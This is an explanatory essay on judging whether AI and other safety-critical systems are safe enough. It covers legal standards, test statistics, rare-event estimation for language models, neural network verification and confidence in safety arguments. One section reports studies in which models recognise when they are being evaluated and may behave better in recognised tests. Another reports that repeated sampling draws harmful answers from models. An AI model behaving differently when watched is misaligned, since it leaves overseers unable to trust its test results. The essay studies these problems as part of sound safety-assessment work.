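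The opponents were wrong about the text, though a phrase like "exclude the possibility" could easily start such a rumour. The episode shows that people who hear about an intermediate standard readily mistake it for a demand for proof, and that drafters feel they have to say it isn't one.

But a developer learns very little from being told that "reasonable assurance" is not full certainty. Being 60 per cent sure and being 99.99 per cent sure both fall short of certainty, so if the contrast with certainty gave the term its meaning, both would satisfy it equally well. The auditors' definition is more useful only because it includes the word "high", which doesn't depend on that contrast. The rest of the term's meaning has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests specified in a protocol or court decisions.

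"Reasonable care" is an even clearer example. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with it changed the bill, even though both phrases fall equally short of a guarantee. The standard shifted from how confident a developer can be of the result to how the developer behaves. Brookings expected the new wording to mean less rigour about safety but more legal certainty, because courts have spent hundreds of years judging reasonable care by comparing a person's conduct with what a sensible person would have done.

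The June wording also used "reasonable" in two ways. The assurance had to be reasonable, which concerns the strength of the evidence, and the risk had to be not unreasonable, which concerns the model itself. A developer could fail by having excellent evidence that its model was too dangerous, or by having a harmless model but almost no evidence either way. The slogan that developers would have to prove their models safe obscures both qualifications.

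### Two vendors

A guarantee can still change how people respond to "safe enough", even if it doesn't change what the phrase means. Suppose two vendors want to sell the hospital a dosing system. The first presents a safety case and calls its system safe enough for the general wards, and the purchasing committee is satisfied. Then the second vendor brings a brochure with "guaranteed safe" on the cover and spends half an hour describing the rare software faults that its proof excludes. When the first vendor comes back, the committee asks why that vendor's system has no guarantee.

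The philosopher David Lewis's 1996 account of knowledge fits this well. Lewis held that we know something if our evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, apart from those we are properly ignoring. Once somebody draws our attention to a possibility, we are no longer ignoring it. Philosophers call this kind of view contextualism, because the standard for knowledge varies with the conversation. In the first meeting the committee ignored the chance of a rare fault in the blocking program and could truly say that it knew the system was safe enough. After the brochure it can no longer truly say so, although neither the system's danger nor the hospital's threshold has changed.

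Contextualism is disputed. Someone who rejects it can say that the committee knew all along and only lost confidence, or that it never knew. Whichever account is right, the second vendor has changed what the committee is willing to accept without changing the first vendor's product.

Kaas and Habli describe a related effect, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A developer who tells a colleague that the ventilator system scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy may not need to add anything, but a clinician who hears the same figure may need to know what the measure is and how it relates to patients' safety. The clinician needs more explanation, not necessarily stronger evidence. By contrast, the purchasing committee could understand every word of the first vendor's safety case and still want stronger evidence because of what the other vendor said.

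Whether to want more than "safe enough" depends on what the guarantee covers. Suppose the second vendor has proved only that no dose above 20 units reaches a nurse. Trials put its system's rate of harmful errors with doses below that limit at one in 8,000, compared with one in 20,000 for the first vendor's system. If the threshold is one in 10,000 and the trials are about right, the second vendor's system is not safe enough despite its guarantee, while the first vendor's is safe enough without one.

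The committee would be right to reconsider, though, if the second vendor's proof were cheap and producing it exposed real faults. The hospital would then have learned of a precaution that it could reasonably require of the first vendor too. Under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, that can change whether the first system is safe enough. A rival with a better alarm and no proof could have the same effect, because it would also show that there is an affordable way to prevent harm.

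The first vendor can reduce the damage by being more explicit. Kaas and Habli suggest that people communicating about safety should follow Grice's maxims, which include being truthful, being relevant and giving the listener enough information but not too much. After the brochure, "safe enough" alone no longer tells the committee enough. The vendor could say that harmful errors are rarer than one in 10,000, that the evidence is a trial on one ward, and that nobody has proved it. The vendor would then be admitting the lack of proof that the committee would otherwise infer, and giving the members a figure and some evidence to debate.

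Persuasion can therefore depend on a guarantee, even one that is only claimed. If the second vendor's proof contained an error, or didn't exist, the first vendor would still have just as much explaining to do until somebody checked.

Some particular texts also depend on the contrast with a guarantee because of their history. The sentence in SB 1047 about full certainty makes sense only as an answer to people who might expect certainty. The European Commission's challenge to "so far as is reasonably practicable" likewise forced British lawyers to defend the phrase against a stricter duty to ensure safety. But the idea behind these texts is older than either dispute. In 1949, the judges in *Edwards v National Coal Board* had to compare a mine with more props to one with fewer.

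## Evidence that covers every case and evidence that covers some

A hospital's claim that its dosing system is safe enough needs evidence, as does a vendor's guarantee. Exhaustive assurance is evidence that covers every case in a defined set. The proof that the blocking program stops every number above 20 is exhaustive because it covers every number the AI could send. Non-exhaustive assurance, such as the hospital's trial on one ward, is evidence from some cases that people extend to the rest by inference.

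Evidence can be exhaustive without being a proof. If the AI could send only whole numbers from 0 to 100, an engineer could feed all 101 of them to the blocking program and check each result, which would be as conclusive as a proof. In both cases the evidence is complete only for a particular set, so anyone who calls evidence exhaustive should say which set it covers.

### Exhaustive over what?

The set might contain inputs, internal states, environments, hazards or reasons for doubt, and evidence that covers all of one set may cover very little of another. Suppose the engineers improve the blocking program to limit the total dose over four hours. The program now has to store earlier doses, and its response to a number depends on them. If an engineer restarts the program before each test and tries every number, the tests cover every input but only one internal state. A proof could cover every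 input and every state and still leave out an environment, such as a ward that stocks concentrated insulin.

Hazards are harder to cover. The hospital's safety case divides wrong doses into those above 20 units and those of 20 units or less, and logic guarantees that every wrong dose falls into one of these groups. But the case also includes the claim that a wrong dose is the only serious way the system can harm a patient, which logic doesn't guarantee. Suppose that on busy nights the dosing system sends so much data over the ward's network that heart monitor alarms reach the nurses a minute late. A patient could die even though every dose was right. The proof about doses would still be correct, and so would any proof that the AI always recommends the best possible dose.

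One common way engineers search for hazards systematically is to list everything the system is supposed to do and ask, for each item, what would happen if the system didn't do it, did more or less of it, did it late, or did something else instead. For an insulin dose, this quickly turns up missed doses, double doses and doses given after the meal they were meant for. The method covers every item on the list, but people write the list, so it wouldn't turn up the delayed alarms unless somebody had included "share the network with the heart monitors" as something the system does.

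Adding "anything else" to the end of a list of hazards makes the list complete, but the safety case then needs evidence about that item, and nobody knows what to test for it.

The hospital can at least estimate how many hazards it has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams look for hazards separately. The first finds 20. The second finds 15, including 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If those 15 are also 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 25 in total. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of doctors might both overlook the network, and the estimate would then be too low.

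Someone could also claim to have answered every doubt about the safety case. Without an independent way to list the possible doubts, this claim means only that they have answered every doubt anyone raised.

### What a clean test record shows

Tests that cover only some cases can still support a precise claim if those cases are a fair sample. Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 independent tests of its dosing system and finds no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For a rate of 3 in 10,000, this is about 0.05. The hospital can therefore rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence, but the true rate could still be three times its threshold of 1 in 10,000.

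After *n* tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of failure, *p*, is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credited this rule to Hanley and recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is probably below 1 in 20.

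The confidence level matters as well as the number of tests. This table gives the number of independent tests that must be run without a failure to support each claim.

| Claimed failure rate | 63% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

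If a driverless car covers a million miles without a crash, we can be only 63 per cent confident that its crash rate is below one per million miles, because a car that crashes once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash.

"95 per cent confidence" means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system before they tested it.

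A single failure raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so if the hospital sees one harmful error, it needs about 47,000 tests to support the claim that 30,000 clean ones would have supported. The hospital can legitimately fix the error and start again, but it can't count the earlier tests, because they were of a different system. It also has to report how many times it started again, because a developer who keeps making changes that don't help will eventually get a clean record by luck.

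### Why testing can't reach very low rates

Engineers first ran into this problem on a large scale with aircraft, because regulators wanted the most critical equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such figures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

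Butler and Finelli also examined ways round the problem. One was to track how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate. In data from one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six fixes. If the trend had continued, programmers would have needed to fix 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. But each bug causes failures less often than the last, so it takes longer to find, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

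Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on the output. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 inputs and they fail independently, both fail on the same input only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so the versions may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment to establish independence at such low rates would itself take too long.

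They found one exception, which matters for the hospital. The amount of testing needed may be feasible for a system that handles few inputs in real use and that engineers can test much faster than it normally runs. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but the dosing system makes only 100,000 recommendations a year. If a test on a simulated patient takes a tenth of a second, the hospital can run three million in three and a half days, enough to support a claim of one in a million.

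Those tests are only as good as the simulated patients and the judge that decides whether each dose is harmless. Looking back at their 1993 paper on the limits of testing, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computers had become fast enough to simulate far more testing, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted. If the hospital's judge misses half of all harmful errors at random, the upper limit that a clean record supports for the rate of harmful errors is twice as high as it would be with a perfect judge. If the judge compares each dose with what doctors gave in the past, and doctors routinely gave too much to patients with kidney disease, no number of tests will expose that error.

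The earlier paper examined testing, extrapolation, redundant design and good engineering practice, and concluded that even in combination they often fell short of the required figure by several orders of magnitude. Other writers often cite it as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini deny setting such a limit. The rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for more tests, and they call it absurd to apply one limit to everything from a few lines of code in a nuclear plant to a national air traffic system.

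Industry responded to these findings rather oddly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the main international standard for safety-related electronics highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, even though the standard says this testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the emergency protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, while a later design was allowed to fail at most once in a billion.

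A clean record is even less useful as evidence that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case claiming that the yearly probability is below one in ten million. The developer would need about 30 million years of use to support that claim with a clean record alone, so it has to argue from something else, such as what the model can't do.

### When tests are a poor sample of use

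The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and that a failure is as likely in each test as it will be in real use. For AI systems, both assumptions are often false.

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 tests come from 100 patients, with 100 readings each. If the AI tends to get a patient either always right or always wrong, the tests provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the limit is about 3 in 100 patients. The hospital might not notice, because the report would still list 10,000 tests with no harmful errors.

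Changed conditions have a similar effect. A trial on one ward is weak evidence about a ward with sicker patients, and with language models even trivial changes can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that an innocent rewording of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests one wording therefore learns little about the others.

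An adversary looks for inputs on which the system fails and can keep trying, so the average failure rate among ordinary users is the wrong figure to use. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without tricks to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Frontier models may well do better, but repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting a harmful answer from them. If a harmful answer turns up once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one.

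Another problem is that a language model, unlike a valve, might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which transcripts in a mixed set came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest scored highest, and the companies have since released more capable models.

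This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. There is some evidence that they do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which its model Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite experiments in which models behaved differently on safety tests after researchers manipulated the internal signals associated with such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

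*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

In the worst case, a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and those tests are no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of three million clean tests, only 30,000 are informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but tests that look more like real use would, and so would evidence from inside the model.

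### Estimating failures too rare to see

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for failures to happen.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most dangerous questions in a test to predict how dangerous the worst question will be in a much larger set. For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line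 to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the prediction.

Forecasts of misuse across 90,000 questions, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but a factor of ten is the difference between a limit of one in a million and one in 100,000. The method assumes that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test, so it does not account for adversaries who try something new.

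Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the estimate is the average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over answers *x* from the altered model, where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct testing, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

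The altered model has to be able to produce every harmful answer the original might give. If it's good at producing bomb recipes but almost never produces subtly wrong medical advice, the estimate will usually leave out the bad advice and look reassuring even if the original model gives such advice.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. They adjust the weight of each answer so that the total probability stays the same. On a small model that writes children's stories, they estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.29 in 100,000, close to the 1.24 in 100,000 they got from more than a million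 direct samples. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. But the 1.29 figure is an average of 40 runs, and the typical variation between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run could have badly misled a developer.

For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might require nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous step has happened, and each of those chances is easy to estimate. They tried this on models with one to four layers, estimating the probability that a model would produce a particular word or word fragment. These probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. They also found that the best method depends on whether overestimates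 or underestimates are worse. A method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety reviewer probably would.

These methods can make testing much more efficient, but they produce estimates rather than proved bounds. Some existing methods return an estimate of exactly zero when they find no failures, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. They also rely on an automatic judge to recognise a failure, and each works for a given question or population of questions, which somebody has to choose.

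### Proofs about neural networks

Another approach is to look inside the network and prove something about every input. The hospital might want to prove that whenever a patient's blood sugar is below 4 millimoles per litre, the AI recommends less than one unit of insulin, whatever the patient's age, weight and kidney function. No amount of testing could establish this, because blood sugar and weight can take infinitely many values.

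Most of the research concerns ReLU networks, in which each artificial neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A complete verifier always correctly determines whether such a network meets the requirement, if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster, but it sometimes fails to approve a network that meets the requirement. If designed correctly, it never approves a network that breaks the requirement.

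For example, suppose a network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs *x* − 0.5 when that is positive, the second outputs 0.5 − *x* when that is positive, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is their sum, and the requirement is that it never exceeds 0.8. An incomplete verifier might bound each neuron separately at 0.5, which shows only that the sum is at most 1, so it can't prove that the network meets the requirement. A complete verifier would check two cases. If *x* is at least 0.5, the second neuron outputs zero, and if *x* is less than 0.5, the first does. The sum is at most 0.5 in both cases, so the requirement holds.

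Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 neurons might have up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Verifiers can usually discard most of these in large groups, but not always. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, and cites a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

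*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard in this sense even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives evidence that a little random variation in the weights doesn't remove the difficulty either, which suggests that it isn't limited to a few contrived networks. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is thought to be harder still for networks that use rounded numbers, as networks on real computers do, than for idealised ones, and for some networks that process graphs, no algorithm can always give the answer.

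Some networks are easier to verify, though. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that for two simple designs, the work grows only as a power of the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight boundary. With two inputs, 100 boundaries divide the possible inputs into at most 5,051 regions, and within each region the network is a simple linear formula that a computer can check quickly. With ten inputs, there could be more than 19 trillion regions. A hospital that wants a verifiable AI therefore has good reason to use few inputs.

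Until recently, theorists could also use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that some problems must take very long to solve. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve every 3-SAT puzzle in substantially less than exponential time. In 3-SAT, one looks for a way to make *n* statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the hypothesis and the kind of lower bound on running time that follows from it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis are therefore no longer reasons to think verification must be slow.

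The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make verification fast. An algorithm that took 2 to the power of √*n* steps would have been enough to refute the hypothesis, but for *n* = 10,000 it would still take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers run every tool on the same hardware, with networks and requirements in standard formats, to measure how fast the tools are and how large a network they can handle. Frontier models are still far too large for these tools. Hatfield-Dodds considered even a few billion weights far too many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes an attempt to raise the limit by dividing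 a network among several processors, as developers do when they train large models.

Expressing the requirements may be a bigger obstacle than size. The competition's standard format expresses them as linear constraints on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. "If blood sugar is below 4, the dose is below 1" fits this format well, but a ban on harmful advice doesn't, so even a verifier of unlimited speed couldn't check the ban in that form.

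### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people argue that this effort is pointless because mathematicians have proved that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI. They usually cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which builds on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

No checker can tell, for every dosing program, whether it ever exceeds 20 units. For any program, someone could write a dosing program that first runs it and then, if it ever stops, recommends 50 units. This dosing program exceeds 20 units if and only if the original program stops. A checker that worked for every dosing program could therefore be used to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program does, except those that all programs have or that none has.

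The theorem rules out a single procedure that takes any program and always returns a correct yes or no, but a proof about one particular program is still possible. The hospital's engineers can prove that their blocking program enforces the cap, just as others have proved properties of operating systems and messaging apps. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know". A regulator that allowed only programs with a proof would reject some safe ones, but it would not have to solve Turing's problem.

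Some programs may be safe even though they can't be proved safe from a given set of mathematical axioms. Engineers can usually deal with this by choosing a different design.

The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. If a language model reads at most 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and always writes a limited amount in reply, it has a finite number of possible inputs, and someone could in principle check them all. That number has about 4,700 digits, so checking every input is impossible in practice. Engineers can reduce the work by simplifying the system, but they can't remove the limit set by Rice's theorem. A model that can store notes and write and run programs is much closer to the unlimited machines that the theorem covers.

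The theorem does not affect a bound on risk. The hospital's trial supports an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for one system in one setting, and the theorem has no bearing on whether the trial was a fair sample.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a newer result that appears to be more directly about AI safety. They show that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once, but everything depends on their definitions:

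- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs *A* on the program's own code. If *A* outputs "well-behaved", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If *A* is safe, it can't output "well-behaved", because the program would then run forever and the output would be false. So *A* outputs something else and the program stops. A person who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved. That person has solved a problem that *A* can never solve, so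 *A* is not an AGI.

Adding the answer to *A* doesn't help, because that creates a new system, and someone can write another program that calls the new system with that program as input. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also relax the definition of safety to let a system state a probability within 0.25 of the true one. Even then, the system has to abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

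The proof seems sound, but the person's advantage is narrow. The person can answer because the program depends on *A*'s answer, not the person's. Someone could also write a program that telephones a particular mathematician, asks whether the program will stop, and runs forever if the mathematician says yes. The mathematician can't correctly say yes, though everybody else can see that an honest mathematician will refuse and that the program will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't mean to show that human reasoning is superior. But an AI could therefore fail their test for AGI while being better than every human at everything except questions about its own answers.

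Their definition of safety is also very different from the one in a safety case. A system that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would be safe, since it would have made no false claim, while a system that once misjudged a harmless puzzle would be unsafe. The hospital's dosing system, which is allowed one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations, would also be unsafe, so the main theorem places no limit on how capable it can be. The relaxed version doesn't change this, because it still requires the system to be nearly right about every program, whereas the hospital only limits how often errors happen.

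Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. More speculatively, they suggest that questions about a system's own answers could arise naturally once AI is in general use. For instance, an AI that reviews software will presumably be given programs that consult that same AI. If it answers "don't know" about such a program, the developer can use a different reviewer or change the program so that it no longer consults the AI reviewing it.

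## How sure must one be that the threshold is met?

When the hospital reports, with 95 per cent confidence, that its dosing system makes fewer than one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations, the 95 per cent describes how well the evidence supports that error rate. More tests can raise the hospital's confidence without changing the risk to its patients.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety claim to a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and their past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95 per cent describes the forecaster's record, not tomorrow's weather. The same applies when the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of rain, because it could come from a good or a bad forecaster.

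The hospital can also claim a lower error rate from the same tests by accepting less confidence, or claim more confidence by accepting a higher rate. The 30,000 clean tests that support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence also support a rate below 1 in 30,000 with 63 per cent confidence, or below about 1 in 6,500 with 99 per cent. A regulator who sets a maximum error rate but no confidence level therefore lets the hospital pick whichever pair looks best.

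Statistical confidence accounts only for luck in the choice of tests, not for the chance that the judge of the results was biased or that the trial ward was unusual. Before switching the system on, the hospital needs to know how far to trust the whole argument.

### Knowing, and still being wrong

Kaas and Habli hold that a safety case gives people fallible knowledge of a system's safety. They start from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that this isn't enough, because a justified belief can be true by chance. Kaas and Habli therefore add that the justification must come from a reliable process, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. On their account, the hospital's committee knows that the dosing system is safe enough if the system is safe enough, the committee believes that it is, and the justification for that belief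 comes from a reliable process.

The knowledge is fallible because the same careful process could have led them to a false belief. If the system turns out to be dangerous, they never knew it was safe, though they had good reason to think they did.

Kaas and Habli attribute the fallibility of a safety case to its use of informal argument. Unlike a proof, the argument is made in ordinary language, and new facts can undermine it. For example, a claim that held for trained staff may fail when untrained staff take over. They see this openness to challenge as an advantage because people should re-examine safety claims.

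The reliability condition doesn't rule out all luck. Suppose the hospital sends version 4 of its AI to a careful laboratory, where a technician loads version 3 by mistake. Version 3 passes, and the laboratory reports that version 4 did. The committee reads the report and concludes that version 4 is safe. That belief is true, because version 4 happens to be just as safe as version 3, and the committee formed it reliably, because this laboratory's reports are almost always right. But nobody has tested the version on the wards, so it seems wrong to say that the committee knows it is safe.

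Kaas and Habli claim only to reduce the problem of luck and leave the wider philosophical dispute aside. They could reply that the committee's real process was "reading a report on the wrong version", which is unreliable. But one can describe almost any process narrowly enough to make it count as reliable or unreliable, and the committee had no way to tell which description applied to it.

Patients who receive version 4 are no worse off for the mix-up. But the mix-up matters for later decisions, because a hospital that keeps installing untested versions will eventually install a dangerous one. A regulator therefore has reason to ask how the hospital reached the right answer. The remedy in this case is a routine check that the tested and installed files are identical.

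An account of knowledge also doesn't settle how sure the committee should be. A process can be reliable whether it misleads people once in a hundred times or once in a million, but for a very dangerous system the difference is enormous.

### When doubt about the argument swamps the number

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then:

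P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the total risk. The developer's figure of one in a billion, which applies if the argument is sound, adds almost nothing. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

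Retraction and error rates in published research are, at best, a rough guide to how often careful arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. Most of these errors were slips in rounding or copying, which needn't change a conclusion, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted.

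The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York is a better illustration. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. Physicists argued, in about 30 steps, that the chance of this was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make the chance of a flaw in the argument about 0.3 per cent. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

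Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so P(*X* | not *A*) may be small, but it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. To estimate it, we have to ask what we would believe if we had never heard the argument. We would still be confident that dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster, because there is no plausible way it could, but we would be much less confident about a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

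When a developer claims a risk of one in a billion, doubt about that figure is mostly a reason to think the true risk is higher, because almost any other value would be higher. If the claimed risk were 30 per cent, the true risk could just as well be lower.

The formula applies to proofs too. If a developer proves that a catastrophe is impossible, P(*X* | *A*) is zero, but the second half of the sum remains. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into faults of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their theory of nuclear reactions was sound, but their model of the bomb left out the contribution of one form of lithium. A proof that a computer has checked is very unlikely to contain a fault in its reasoning, but such a check would not have caught the omission in the bomb designers'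 model.

Adding a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, physicists argued that these would evaporate. They added that any black holes that didn't evaporate would also keep their electric charge, whereas dangerous ones would have to lose it. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But the arguments may share a mistake, as separately written versions of a program can.

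### A worst case from partial confidence

The hospital may have no idea how dangerous its system would be if its argument were wrong. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to manage without that number, known as conservative Bayesian reasoning. An expert states only a doubt, *x*, that the system's probability of failure on each use is at most *y*. The method then assumes the worst that is consistent with this statement. With probability 1 − *x* the failure rate is exactly *y*, and with probability *x* the system fails every time. The chance that it fails on its next use is therefore

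(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with a failure certain if the argument is wrong.

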